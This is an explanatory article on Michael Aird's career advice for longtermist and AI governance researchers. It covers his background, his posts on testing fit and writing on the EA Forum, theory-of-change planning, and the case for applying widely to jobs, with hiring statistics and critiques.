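# Michael Aird's career advice for longtermist and AI governance researchers

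## Who Michael Aird is and how his advice came to be written

Michael Aird is a researcher turned grantmaker who has advised people on research careers since 2020. Most of them came to him through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. His advice is in two podcast interviews, which together last about seven hours, and in a few posts and many comments on the EA Forum, the public discussion site where effective altruists post research, advice and job openings.

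Much of the advice concerns longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. AI governance is work on the policies, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI, as distinct from technical research on making AI systems safe. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), the second of the two podcast interviews, Aird described the AI governance work of his team of about eight people. One researcher had traced how, and how quickly, other developers reproduce an advance in large language models. Another was studying how American export controls affect China. The team was also building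 a database of policy ideas that the US government might carry out within five to ten years, and Aird was surprised that nobody had already made such a list.

### Testing fit and career capital

Most of the advice is based on two ideas, testing fit and building career capital. Testing fit means trying a kind of work to find out whether one is good at it and likes it. Career capital is whatever a person gains now that will help them have more impact later. Aird's *Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?* (2022) lists knowledge, skills, connections and credentials as examples.

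A test of fit is useful because it might change a decision, so a trial summer of research has little value as a test for someone who will go into research regardless. Career capital is useful even when plans stay the same, but much of it is specific to one field. For example, a good reputation on the EA Forum probably matters little at a finance ministry.

A research fellowship shows a person whether she enjoys the work and also gives her a reference and perhaps a publication. Aird heavily favours activities that offer both kinds of benefit. His favourite is applying for real positions, since he thinks even a failed application may teach the applicant something and bring her to an employer's attention.

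### From teaching to grantmaking

Aird worked as a teacher and a stand-up comedian before going into research. Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea* lists his background as political and cognitive psychology. He told Hear This Idea that he first cared about doing good because of malaria and extreme poverty, and that his views gradually moved towards AI risk.

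Aird entered the field through a wide job search. In 2019 he applied for about 20 roles of very different types and levels and got two offers, both for jobs he had not expected to suit him. He describes the search in a comment on Aird and Akash's *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* (2022), hereafter the applications post, and it is clearly one source of that post's argument.

Aird then held several short research positions. His EA Forum profile, *MichaelA*, lists three, all involving longtermist research: researcher and writer at Convergence Analysis, summer research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He then joined Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, where he worked on nuclear risk and later co-led the AI governance and strategy team with Amanda El-Dakhakhni. While there,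 he was also a guest fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants. By the time he wrote the applications post, he had sat on several hiring committees and judged many grant applications, so he could draw on experience as both an applicant and an evaluator.

Aird posted a passage from about August 2020 on the benefits of his Forum posts and early research beneath his *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* (2021), hereafter the 2021 notes. He thought the work had improved his thinking, widened his network, and sped up his career by giving employers evidence of what he could do. Other writers cited him, most often for a database of published estimates of existential risk. At least two of the citations were in reports outside the Forum. One of these reports was by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Aird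 also reviewed that report and heard that his comments had improved it. An organisation he respected told him that one of his posts had prompted an internal discussion of its theory of change, the account of how its work is supposed to affect the world.

Aird noted that many of the citations used his posts as handy summaries and did not suggest that he had changed anyone's mind. He was unsure how much it mattered to be well known among effective altruists, and he warned that his experience might not generalise. Convergence Analysis also employed him for part of the period, so he was not always writing alone and unpaid. People whose posts got no replies seldom write about the results, so accounts like his probably overrepresent success.

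In 2023 Aird moved towards mainstream policy research. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and was its co-director until November 2023, according to IAPS's *Michael Aird*. He then joined RAND, a large American policy research institute, first as a technology and security policy fellow and later as an associate director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND built that center on two earlier ones, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. Aird arrived in the early months of the center's predecessor and helped the operation grow to more than 100 people, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird*.

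Aird has left RAND, though some online biographies still place him there. On 20 December 2025 he wrote on the EA Forum that he would soon join Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants to reduce risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. He is now its AI Program Director and leads its AI grantmaking, with nine colleagues whose subjects range from verifying how computing power is used to the possible sentience of digital minds. He also sits on the board of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (MATS, *Michael Aird*), and the Centre for the Governance of AI lists him as an affiliate (GovAI, *Michael Aird*).

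Aird's limited experience and the places he had worked affect how to read his advice. He was fairly new to the field when he wrote most of it. The 2021 notes came about two years after his 2019 job search, and even as a senior manager at Rethink Priorities he gave his career stage on the Forum as zero to five years of work. He was therefore close to the problems of people trying to get in, but had seen few of the careers he advised on play out. He wrote the main posts before he went to RAND, when his research jobs had all been at organisations in or near effective altruism, and before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought many new people and institutions into AI policy.

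### From conference calls to published posts

Aird's advice began in calls, mostly at EA conferences, with people who wanted to test their fit for research, write on the Forum or learn about some area of effective altruism. He kept recommending the same things, so he collected the links and notes in a Google document that he could share. After more than 30 such calls, he turned the document into a public post, the 2021 notes, published on 27 March 2021. Many people had told him the document was useful, though he joked that they might all be liars and sycophants.

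Thanks from people Aird has just helped for free are weak evidence that his advice worked, and nobody appears to have compared how his advisees later fared with similar people who never spoke to him. Otherwise, there are only occasional testimonials. In one, a reader commented beneath the applications post that Aird had given him the gist of it in a one-to-one meeting at an EA Global conference the year before. The reader, who was busy with a PhD, had since made more applications than he otherwise would have, though fewer than Aird recommends, and had got a couple of interviews that surprised him.

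That comment also shows how the posts grew out of Aird's conversations. He was already telling people to apply for more things in 2021, and the advice takes up a few lines near the end of the 2021 notes. A year later, he quickly drafted a separate post about applications, which he and Akash then edited and expanded. They published it on 12 April 2022 with a warning that it mostly reflected Aird's thinking and that parts of that thinking might be off. It scored highest of the three main posts in the Forum's voting, with 145 points against 112 for the 2022 list and 98 for the 2021 notes. Votes measure attention, though, and a post with a blunt title and one clear instruction has an advantage over a page of links in attracting it.

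*Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?*, hereafter the 2022 list, followed on 26 June 2022, fifteen months after the earlier post. By then Aird estimated that he had given career advice to more than 200 people in the EA community since 2020. This count is probably not quite comparable with the earlier one, because it covers career advice in general rather than calls about a particular set of questions.

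Parts of the list came from a collection of resources that Aird had put together, with help from colleagues including Peter Wildeford, for people who applied to Rethink Priorities and did not get an offer. These first readers had wanted a job at an EA research organisation and now needed to know what to do next. The published version was still slanted towards people in that position, and Aird acknowledged this.

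He now treats the 2022 list as the replacement for the 2021 notes. An update at the top of the notes directs readers to the list first, and in the list he describes the notes as more thorough but less prioritised and less up to date, to be read after everything else if at all. The difference is mainly in the editing, since the notes were a loose collection of useful material and in the list, fifteen months later, he marked in bold the items he expected to help most people.

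The first of his interviews, with Hear This Idea in 2022, lasts nearly four hours. Aird says he used it to gather all the advice that readers of his list would most often want. It covers whether to stay in academia, how to look for work at research organisations that care about impact, and how to write so that readers can see how confident the author is and why. Rethink Priorities also lists his experience of investigating nuclear security among the topics. In the same year, he prepared slides for a workshop on building a theory of change for one's research.

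The 2023 interview applies the general advice to AI governance. It runs to about three and a half hours, and its hosts opened it with a pitch for a vacancy on the Rethink Priorities team. Aird has often advised people on entering a field while hiring or making grants in it. This gives him a reason to want more applicants, as he acknowledges when he argues that employers welcome speculative applications. His advice may still be right, but he loses nothing when an applicant wastes an afternoon, so the case for applying widely has to be judged by what applicants gain and lose.

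### The university talks

The most recent version of Aird's advice is a talk called "Careers and Projects", which he gave to university AI safety groups while he was at RAND. Boston University AI Safety & Alignment's *Careers and Projects with Michael Aird* describes it as a talk on planning a career for impact, growth and personal fit, open to anyone. Groups at Georgia Tech, MIT, Brown and the University of Wisconsin–Madison co-hosted the event. AI Safety Initiative - Georgia Tech's *Careers and Projects w/ Michael Aird* gives both a room and an online link, and lists 108 attendees, compared with 18 for Boston. The shared title and overlapping hosts suggest that a single talk was relayed to several campuses, though Aird may have given it more than once.

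The organisers introduced him as an associate director of the RAND center, using its present name. The talk therefore took place after he joined RAND around the end of 2023, most likely well after, and before he moved to Longview around the start of 2026. On 29 March 2025 he spoke at a symposium on transformative AI at the University of Chicago, according to CAIAC (2025), a student AI safety group at Columbia University whose members travelled to the event. They did not record his subject.

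Both "Careers and Projects" announcements credit Aird's talks with helping hundreds of people move into AI safety and other high-impact careers. This claim comes from an event invitation, which doesn't give a count of the people who moved or say what they would have done otherwise. The topic at least fits what he had been saying for years. In his December 2025 comment about moving to Longview, he repeated his standard view that people should keep a fairly low bar for applying and think hard once they have a work trial or an offer.

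### Whom the advice is for

Aird says his 2022 list is for people interested in research careers, careers guided by longtermism, or jobs at EA organisations, and he expects it to be more useful the more of these interests a reader has. He also expects it to help most at the start of a career, because people with relevant experience will already know many of the resources or not need them. A civil servant with ten years' experience who wants to work on AI from inside government is at the edge of this audience, or outside it.

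Aird writes in the 2021 notes that he emphasises research jobs at EA organisations "just because that's what I know best", and he does not claim they are the best jobs. He says that many important roles involve neither research nor EA organisations, and that he is happy for many effective altruists to put other causes ahead of longtermism. He also notes that he mentions organisations he has worked for, and that he speaks only for himself.

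Aird ranks causes, though not jobs. He told Hear This Idea in 2023 that not everyone should work on AI risk, and that one more person could do about as much good working on some other problems, such as existential risk from biology. But he thought there were few such problems, and placed AI among the top five or so. His advice on testing fit and making applications hardly depends on longtermism, so readers who doubt longtermism can still use it. His suggestions of what to read and which questions to research depend on longtermism a good deal more.

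## Testing fit through research and writing: the 2021 notes and the 2022 list

People who wonder whether they would make good researchers can find out fairly easily by doing some research. The projects Aird suggests in the 2021 notes require no employer, degree or grant. A beginner picks a question, writes something about it, posts it on the EA Forum and learns from the response.

### First projects

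Aird's 2021 notes link to public lists of open research questions to help readers choose one to work on. One list sorts questions by academic discipline, so readers can find those that suit their training. Another, his own "Crucial questions for longtermists", is an attempt to map the whole field. When a reader proposed adding another list, Aird declined. While explaining his decision, he removed one of his own and marked another as less noteworthy. He conceded that his writings had "perhaps undue prominence" in the post.

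Aird also suggests first posts that don't require original research, such as book reviews. He passes on an idea from Linch, another Forum writer, to take an influential paper or blog post and try to find every factual and conceptual error in it. That suits a beginner because someone else has already chosen the question and gathered the evidence.

Summaries and collections are even easier to write. In *Suggestion* (2020), Aird urged more effective altruists to post summaries of useful ideas and collections of sources, quotations and definitions. Someone learning a topic gathers this material anyway, so posting it takes little extra work and saves others the search. In *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* (2021), he argued that because the community was small, new and young, many obviously needed databases did not yet exist, and almost anyone could make one. People have surely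 filled some of those gaps since. A language model can now produce a passable summary in a minute, so an employer can probably learn less about an author from a summary than in 2021.

Many people hesitate to post because their idea might be old or might miss something everyone else in the field knows. Aird thinks the main downside of such a post is the writer's wasted time, since she could have learned the same thing faster by reading than by slowly writing it up. He suggests writing a rough version if she can do it quickly, and otherwise asking around or posting a short question that outlines the idea and asks what to read. He expects a weak post to do readers little harm, because it gets few votes and soon drops off the front page, and commenters can point out its mistakes.

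Aird briefly encourages others to consider Anki, a flashcard program that shows each card at longer intervals as the user keeps getting it right. He makes and uses Anki cards himself. Psychologists have good evidence that spaced self-testing helps people remember facts. It is less clear whether forgetting facts is what holds new researchers back, and Aird offers no evidence on that.

Forecasting is a better test of fit. On sites such as Metaculus, people assign probabilities to questions that will later have a definite answer. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Few research projects give a beginner feedback that clear. A commenter on the 2021 notes, who seems to have worked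 at an organisation that hires such researchers, called a top forecasting rank an underrated credential. Aird made a similar suggestion to people applying to Rethink Priorities in *Some resources I think might be useful to the kinds of people…*. In the 2022 list he suggests only that readers could practise forecasting, which is more realistic, since few people can reach the top of a leaderboard.

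### Applications first, independent research second

Aird later gave these projects lower priority. The 2022 list, which takes a few minutes to read, opens with jobs, internships, research training programmes and grants to apply for. Independent research comes much later, in a section on what to do with any time left over after making a lot of applications. He reasons that a position won through an application will probably improve a person's skills and self-knowledge far more than anything she could arrange alone.

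He also warns that entirely independent research is often bad for people's happiness, productivity and ability to learn quickly. He expects that most people would do better with a mentor, or at least with regular feedback and an "accountability buddy" to whom they report their progress. A buddy who knows nothing about the subject can still help someone finish a draft on time, but noticing that the draft rests on a mistake takes someone who knows the subject.

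In Aird's 2021 notes, a beginner picks a topic from a directory and then looks for readers. His 2022 list adds the option of asking a potential mentor which topics they might like to supervise. A topic chosen this way may interest her less, but at least one informed person wants to read the result.

Aird gives no data for his warning about working alone, and some people do thrive that way, but the warning fits his own experience. In May 2021, he wrote that he should have asked people who knew more than he did to review his early drafts, and that he would probably have learned a lot from them.

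Aird included some items on the list because people had skipped an obvious step. He found that many who were keen to talk to him about their careers had never worked through the planning process of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, or applied for its free advising. He strongly suggests that most of them do both. For people new to a topic, he recommends finding its entry in the Forum's wiki, reading the works listed there and then perhaps writing to their authors.

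### What Aird's own posts did for him

The 2021 notes rely mainly on Aird's own account from August 2020 as evidence that writing in public is worthwhile. Two months after publishing the notes, he discussed the question more fully and cautiously in *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*. He lists six considerations on each side, roughly in order of how much he thinks they should count. Testing fit and improving one's own knowledge and skills come first among the reasons in favour, ahead of helping readers or impressing employers.

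Aird learned a lot from writing his posts and from a survey he ran about them, but less from the comments than he might have guessed. A beginner who posts and gets no response may therefore still have gained much of the benefit. It also means the most useful feedback will probably come before publication, from a few people who agree to read a draft.

Aird had applied for about 20 roles at EA organisations and often sent his forum posts as writing samples, but they rarely let him skip any part of a selection process. A post replaced a work test, the sample task that employers set applicants, only once. However, several times when he was invited to apply, came close to an offer or got one, people involved in the hiring had read his posts. Some of the invitations were to non-public hiring rounds.

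Aird doubts that the posts made the difference in each case. The same people might have heard of his work anyway, he would have applied to the public hiring rounds even without an invitation, and he thinks the people hiring relied more on work tests than on posts. His history shows that posts can reach people who hire, and by what route, but not how often this happens.

By the spring of 2021, Aird had already done about six months of full-time academic research, which produced one paper, and about a year of longtermist research at EA organisations. An employer with a few hundred past applicants could learn more by checking whether those who had posted did better in its work tests than the rest. But able and keen people probably post more anyway, so the comparison would make posting look more useful than it is.

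Aird expects posts to help mostly with research roles and with employers and funders close to effective altruism, because other employers are much less likely to have read them. An academic commenting on *Why don't people post on the Forum?* added that career incentives discourage busy university researchers from writing for the Forum, especially those seeking tenure or running large labs.

Aird thinks the most common good reason not to post is the time it takes. He has also held back several pieces because of information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading information, even true information. Merely drawing attention to a dangerous idea can be harmful. He saw signs that posting had slightly harmed his own reputation, a risk he associates with people who publish many quick posts, "people very much like me". He sympathises with people who are afraid to post, but thinks fear stops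 them more often than it should.

Public response can be a poor guide to talent, especially early on. A commenter on *Why don't people post on the Forum?* recalled a contribution that got 20 points and thought they would never have tried again if it had got 3. The time of posting can account for a gap that size, so a person who treats her first score as a test of fit may quit for no good reason. In *When you should not write on the EA Forum*, meugen (2025) objects that even good feedback can come too soon. meugen argues that an idea needs a period of independent thinking before a community discusses it, and that constant posting may dilute it. This objection applies most to someone developing an original argument and hardly at all to someone writing a summary or collection, which Aird suggests beginners try.

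### Learning as a research assistant

Research assistants, unlike people writing alone, have a reader who needs their work. In May 2021, Aird used *MichaelA's Quick takes* (2019), his running thread of short posts, to publish notes from a call with an assistant to a researcher he considered great. The assistant was sure he had learned more than he would have in a PhD. He mostly wrote literature reviews that the senior researcher then used. A supervisor who will rely on a review has a strong reason to point out its flaws, whereas one who only has to grade a student's separate project can skim it.

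The drawback was that the assistant had no work of his own. He had not learned to choose projects or start a piece of writing from nothing. He also had no public work under his name, which bothered him because he likes having his name on things. The job was therefore good for building research skills but a weaker test of whether he could run his own projects.

Aird had now heard from two people who had worked in assistant roles, both very positive about them, and he wondered whether these roles should join PhDs among the paths that effective altruists usually recommend. He recognized that their experiences might not generalize, because such jobs may attract the kind of person who enjoys them. However, the assistant said he would not have expected the role to suit him.

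HStencil, who had spent a few years as a research assistant in or near economics at a large university, replied that everything depends on the supervisor and that Aird's two cases described work for good ones. HStencil said that bad supervisors are common, at least in academia, and harder to spot in advance than one would think, and that working for one can be "positively nightmarish". Aird, who had never been a research assistant or employed one, accepted this as a useful counterpoint that should help people decide whether to seek such roles and which to take.

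The two also differed on how to get such a job. In the 2021 notes, Aird raises the idea of offering to assist someone who is doing great work. He later said he only vaguely remembered hearing that this works surprisingly often with EA researchers. HStencil's impression was that non-students rarely succeed by emailing professors unprompted, and that universities advertise full-time posts, some of them on shared job boards. Both could be right, Aird about EA researchers and HStencil about universities. For someone outside a university, applying for an advertised post looks more likely to work, and it would be sensible to talk to the supervisor's former assistants first.

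Aird suggests considering a graduate degree, ideally supervised by an excellent researcher who either works on high-priority topics or is flexible enough to let a student work on them.

### Showing how sure one is

The first reading Aird recommends on doing good research is a 2017 essay on reasoning transparency by Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Reasoning transparency means showing readers how confident the writer is in each claim and why. For example, a writer who claims that export controls have slowed Chinese AI developers might give the claim a probability of about 70%, name the single report that most of the case depends on, and admit to having spoken to nobody in the industry. Readers can then decide how much to rely on the claim and where to check it.

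Aird does this in small ways in his own posts. He puts asterisks beside texts he has not read properly, states how much research he has done before giving advice about research, and uses italics for guesswork and personal experience. He also separates what he calls his independent impression from his all-things-considered belief. His independent impression is what he would think if he ignored the fact that other people disagree, though he may still take account of their reasons. His all-things-considered belief also gives weight to the disagreement itself, and he tries to base his decisions on this belief.

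In the MichaelA thread, Aird gives the example of his independent impression in 2021 that an unrecoverable dystopia, such as a stable global dictatorship, might plausibly be more likely than human extinction. He thought few people who had studied existential risk would agree, so he held the view less firmly and was less inclined to act on it, but he still reported it. If everyone states only the view they hold after deferring to everyone else, ten people may seem to agree when nine are repeating the tenth. This is an information cascade, and it can make a whole community overconfident.

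Careful hedging makes a text longer, and busy readers may give up on it. Aird therefore pairs Muehlhauser's essay with a guide to writing in the style of an executive summary, with the conclusions first.

### Planning backwards from a decision

In the slides for his 2022 workshop, *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, Aird lists reasons why research can change nothing even when it is accurate, clear and honest about its uncertainty. It may not be relevant to any important topic, or it may be relevant to one but not to any decision. The people who make the decision may find it hard to use, or never see it. In the description of the session at that year's EA Global conference in Washington, Aird states that almost all research lacks the huge impact it could have.

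Working out a theory of change in advance is meant to prevent this, and Aird teaches it through examples of increasingly useful research. In the first, a researcher studies how a worm reacts to more sunlight because earlier studies varied only the temperature. This fills a gap in the literature but improves no important decision. Another researcher studies French disarmament movements because nuclear weapons are dangerous and she lives in France. This topic matters more, but France's arsenal is not one of the biggest sources of nuclear risk. A third researcher first asks funders, policy staff and other researchers what they are unsure about. If they say they don't know how best to prevent huge increases in nuclear arsenals, she studies that, puts the implications for them at the top of her write-up and sends it to them.

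Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a student guide based mainly on Aird's workshop, divides a theory of change into context, outputs, impacts and assumptions. Aird particularly stresses naming the people who would have to act differently. In an invented example from AI policy, a researcher wants public agencies to stop buying AI tools that no outsider has tested.

- **Context.** A government office publishes a model contract that agencies copy when they buy software. It has no clause on outside testing, and the office will revise it in the spring.
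- **Outputs.** She writes a four-page memo with a clause ready to paste in, and a longer report with the evidence.
- **Who must act differently.** Two or three officials draft the contract. Buyers in the agencies then have to enforce it.
- **Intended impact.** Agencies turn down tools that fail the tests, and fewer people suffer from faulty automated decisions.
- **Assumptions.** The officials are free to add a clause, enough competent testers exist, and the tests catch the faults that matter.

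Rough numbers help show where such a plan is weak. Suppose she estimates a 50% chance that the memo reaches the officials in time, a 30% chance that they then adopt the clause, and a 40% chance that an adopted clause leads to real testing. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6%. If one phone call about the office's timetable raised the first figure to 90%, the overall chance would be nearly 11%. She should make that call before she spends months on the report.

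A 6% chance may be well worth taking, and the project can be valuable in other ways. Aird counts testing fit and building career capital as paths to impact, and he says that for many projects most or all of the value will come through the researcher's later work. This is how the workshop fits with his advice to beginners. A book review that no official will read has a reasonable theory of change if it helps the reviewer find out whether she likes research, provided she plans it for that purpose and gets someone competent to criticise it.

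Backward planning works best when the goal is concrete. Effective Thesis cites the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, who distinguishes a product model of research, where the value is mainly in answering specific questions, from an asset model, where it is in the expertise, credibility and networks that researchers build up. In a young field nobody can predict which questions will matter in ten years, so a researcher may do better to start from her interests and work forward. Decision-makers can also be wrong about what they need to know. Aird compares this with Steve Jobs, who, according to one biography, made what he thought people would come to want. Aird thinks research on a question that nobody has asked yet is more likely to fail but achieves more when it succeeds. He suggests mixing the approaches, and thinks researchers should often start with applied questions that other people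 want answered and move towards their own more speculative ones over time.

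## Applying for many jobs instead of deliberating

Aird usually advises people who want to test their fit or build career capital to apply for many real positions, with independent research as a backup for any time left over. He argued this for grants in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* (2021), and Agarwalla's *When in doubt, apply* (2022) encouraged people to apply more widely for both jobs and grants. Three months later, Aird and Akash set out the full argument in the applications post.

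A first application form often takes only 30 to 120 minutes, and people can easily spend longer deciding whether to fill it in. They read about the organisation, talk to its staff and wonder whether they would be willing to move. Most of that effort is wasted, because employers reject most applicants, who then never have to decide whether to take the job. Sending the form doesn't commit anyone to doing the next stage or accepting an offer. Aird and Akash suggest postponing the hard thinking until the applicant faces a work test of many hours or has an offer.

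Another Forum writer compares a job application to a lottery ticket. Someone given a ticket doesn't spend a week planning how to use the winnings, although winning would change her life, because she probably won't win. The writer adds that the effort involved matters too, so retraining in machine learning, which can take hundreds of hours, deserves more thought beforehand than an application form does.

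People are also bad at predicting which jobs they will get. Aird's two job offers in 2019 surprised him, and one of the employers had changed what it was looking for to hire him. Some organisations that turned him down quickly have since asked him to apply for more senior posts. A commenter who had helped run many hiring rounds, evidently at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the post. Finalists often told this commenter that they were surprised to get so far and had applied only because a friend told them to, though employers rarely hear from people who took the same advice and were rejected early.

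Even a failed application can be useful. A work test shows the applicant some of what the job involves, and the employer may remember her. The same commenter regularly searched Open Philanthropy's records of past applicants to fill jobs elsewhere, and had placed several people that way. One went to a think tank and soon afterwards to a very influential role in the White House. But these benefits go mainly to people who do fairly well, because someone who is rejected after the first form has seen no work test and learned very little.

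### How many applications to make

Aird and Akash suggest about 20 applications a year for people who are looking for work and about five for people who plan to stay where they are, since one of the five might be worth changing plans for. They admit that the figures feel "pretty made up" and come mostly from what Aird did, but they are fairly confident in the overall procedure. The applicant quickly guesses how much she would want the job, how much good she could do in it, how likely she is to get it and how long the process would take. If the job seems likely to be among her best 20 options for the year, she applies.

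They do want people to think about the direction of the search, including whether to look in government, universities, companies or EA organisations, whether to do research or operations, and which skills to develop. Reading about a particular job is worthwhile if it helps with those questions. Some employers outside effective altruism also have unpublished criteria that an applicant may need to find out.

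Some invented numbers illustrate what 20 applications might achieve. Filling in the initial application forms would take 10 to 40 hours in total. If each application had a 5% chance of leading to an offer, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 18%.

| Chance of an offer per application | 5 applications | 20 applications | 80 applications |
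|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 55% |
| 1.9% | 9% | 32% | 78% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 98% |

The middle row uses a real figure from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Global conferences. CEA analysed its hiring between January 2021 and April 2022. Its seven main vacancies drew an average of 54 applications each, and about 1.9% of applications led to an offer. Some of those applications were incomplete or careless, so a serious applicant had better odds. CEA hired nearly 5% of the people who passed its initial screening.

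The results are not independent, because the same person makes all 20 applications with the same CV. Suppose that half of all applicants have a 9% chance of an offer from each application and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen applicant gets at least one offer from 20 applications falls from 64% to about 52%. The stronger applicants average nearly two offers, while most of the weaker ones get none, and applicants usually don't know which group they are in.

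CEA estimated that people who passed its initial screening spent an average of 1.9 more hours on the process. Few reached the work trial, which takes about 20 hours. For one product manager job, 52 people applied, 28 had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, seven had a further interview, two did a work trial and one got the job. Someone who made 20 applications to employers like CEA would therefore spend about 18 hours on later stages, on top of the time spent on forms.

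Applicants who repeatedly come close to an offer spend many times more hours than the first forms suggest. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) is a pseudonymous account by someone who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and applied for 20 positions without getting an offer. The hours listed for each application add up to 298, or about 15 per position, and one research programme took 50. The applicant was paid for any of this time in only four of the 20 processes. Aird and Akash are right that the odds improve at later stages, which makes each further step easier to justify, but the total can still be large after a run of near misses.

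### Whether employers want more applicants

Aird and Akash guess that employers would welcome more applicants who are at least 2% likely to be a great fit and at least 10% likely to accept an offer. If every applicant were exactly at those minimums, and fit and willingness to accept were unrelated, 0.2% of applicants (0.02 × 0.10), or about one in 500, would become great hires. The post assumes a two-hour test that takes the employer ten minutes to mark. If all 500 applicants took it, they would spend 1,000 hours on the test and the employer would spend about 83 hours marking.

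That may be worthwhile for the employer, since a great hire could stay for years. If the employer screened the forms first and 48% of applicants got through, as in CEA's main rounds, 240 people would spend a total of 480 hours on the test, and marking would fall to 40 hours. Reading 500 forms at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, nearly as much time as the employer saved on marking, but at 30 seconds each it would take about four. Quick screening would also reject some people who would have been great hires, so the employer would need more applicants to begin with.

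In this example, applicants spend 12 hours on the test for every hour the employer spends marking it. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) therefore objects to hours-long tests at the first stage. If only a tenth of applicants will go through, the rest have wasted their time, so employers should ask for little time at first and more later.

The 10% figure for acceptance has some support from employers. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), a Forum thread in which six recruiters took questions, Dee Kathuria of Open Philanthropy was equally happy with early applicants whose chance of accepting was below 10% and those whose chance was above 90%. By the later stages, Kathuria hoped the chance would be at least 50%.

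A commenter on the applications post worried that large numbers of casual applications leave employers less time for the good ones, and that any filter strong enough to deal with them will reject some good ones too. The commenter suggested that applicants spend at least 15 minutes researching each employer. Aird thought there was "only a small kernel of truth" in this. He argued that a well-run process rejects clearly bad applications in very little time, and that people willing to put in the work at each stage are probably worth evaluating. He agreed that 15 minutes of research often makes sense, mainly for the applicant's own sake.

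Aird's reply works for one extra applicant but less well if everyone follows the advice. If all applicants sent twice as many applications for the same number of jobs, the average chance of success per application would halve. Employers might find better matches, but applicants as a group would do twice the work without getting more jobs.

Another commenter worried less about being rejected than about being hired, because taking an EA job might push out somebody who needed the salary and might then give up on effective altruism. The commenter had volunteered for charities for about 12 years, was financially secure and expected to stay motivated without an EA job. Aird answered that the first choice is often much better than the second, that the runner-up often gets another good offer, and that some employers hire nobody if no applicant is good enough, or hire an extra person if two are. The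 commenter had seen two or three candidates tie for first place in one hiring round, and was only partly persuaded. The worry is most serious for jobs that many people could do about equally well.

### Burnout and rejection

Applying can be hard for reasons besides the time it takes. One commenter complained that EA employers ask enormous questions on their initial application forms, such as how to weigh the moral value of humans against that of animals. The more someone has thought about such a question, the more daunting it is to answer in 45 minutes. The commenter was probably not going to apply to Aird's own organisation, because its form asked how best to spend $10 million on improving the long-term future. Another reader found that keeping all past answers in one document and reusing them saved a lot of time and discouraged perfectionism.

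Kathuria tried Aird's advice before becoming a recruiter. In the 2025 thread, Kathuria described broadly following it at first, burning out halfway through the search, and then volunteering at several organisations while choosing applications more carefully. Finding a job took five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours. Aird's rule would spread roughly that many applications over a year, though few people who need a job can spread out their search that much. Kathuria's own rule of thumb was to change course or give up after about 100 hours without any sign of progress.

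Aird replied that his advice in the post was never merely "just apply". In its opening lines, he tells people to apply if the first form is short and the opportunity seems worth thinking hard about. He thought people should combine this with rules for choosing what to apply to, and with other ways of building career capital, such as courses. He expected that some readers had taken the advice too far, perhaps after reading only the title, but thought the post was "on net a useful nudge". He gave no evidence of this net benefit, and such evidence would be hard to get because people who burn out and leave the field seldom come back to comment.

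Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made about 80 applications over several months before finding a job. Aird and Akash think 50 is probably too many, but Richards would put in at least as much effort if searching again. Richards thinks more people apply too little than too much, but doesn't recommend applying to everything. *Applying to EA orgs* is another recruiter's account of applying to 16 organisations and spending more than 100 hours on the search, despite having already held four part-time EA roles.

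Richards also warns against reading much into rejections. Someone with a 1% chance of success each time will get 20 rejections in a row about 82% of the time. Some rejections have little to do with ability. One organisation turned Richards down because the short answers in Richards's application showed too little commitment to effective altruism, although Richards had been involved in it for nearly a decade.

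Aird agrees that one rejection means little, but he thinks many rejections for the same kind of role do count. In the earlier example with two groups of applicants, someone who starts out equally likely to be in either group has a 48% chance of being in the stronger one after one rejection and a 16% chance after 20. When a commenter described six rejections from a single company, Aird advised applying to many other places as well. Kathuria adds that rejections late in a process are stronger evidence about an applicant's fit than early ones.

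### Competition for AI safety jobs

Competition now looks much tougher than when Aird and Akash wrote in 2022. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, published in 2026, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. Estimates of the time spent on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The article estimates that 500 people going through a four-hour process spend 2,000 hours on a single vacancy, or about 200 hours if only a tenth of them make a serious effort.

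Language models have made initial application forms easier to complete, which weakens the case that employers want more applications. Recruiters told the same interviewers about CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and about candidates who could not discuss the experience they claimed on a call. The problem extends beyond AI safety. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes an engineering director in Canada whose small company stopped taking open applications because it received too many written by AI. In December 2025, Aird still recommended a low bar for applying.

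Employers can be short of suitable people even when many apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent posts about hiring, found that openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. According to the review, even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so luck plays a large part. That is a good reason to apply to several similar programmes before drawing any conclusion.

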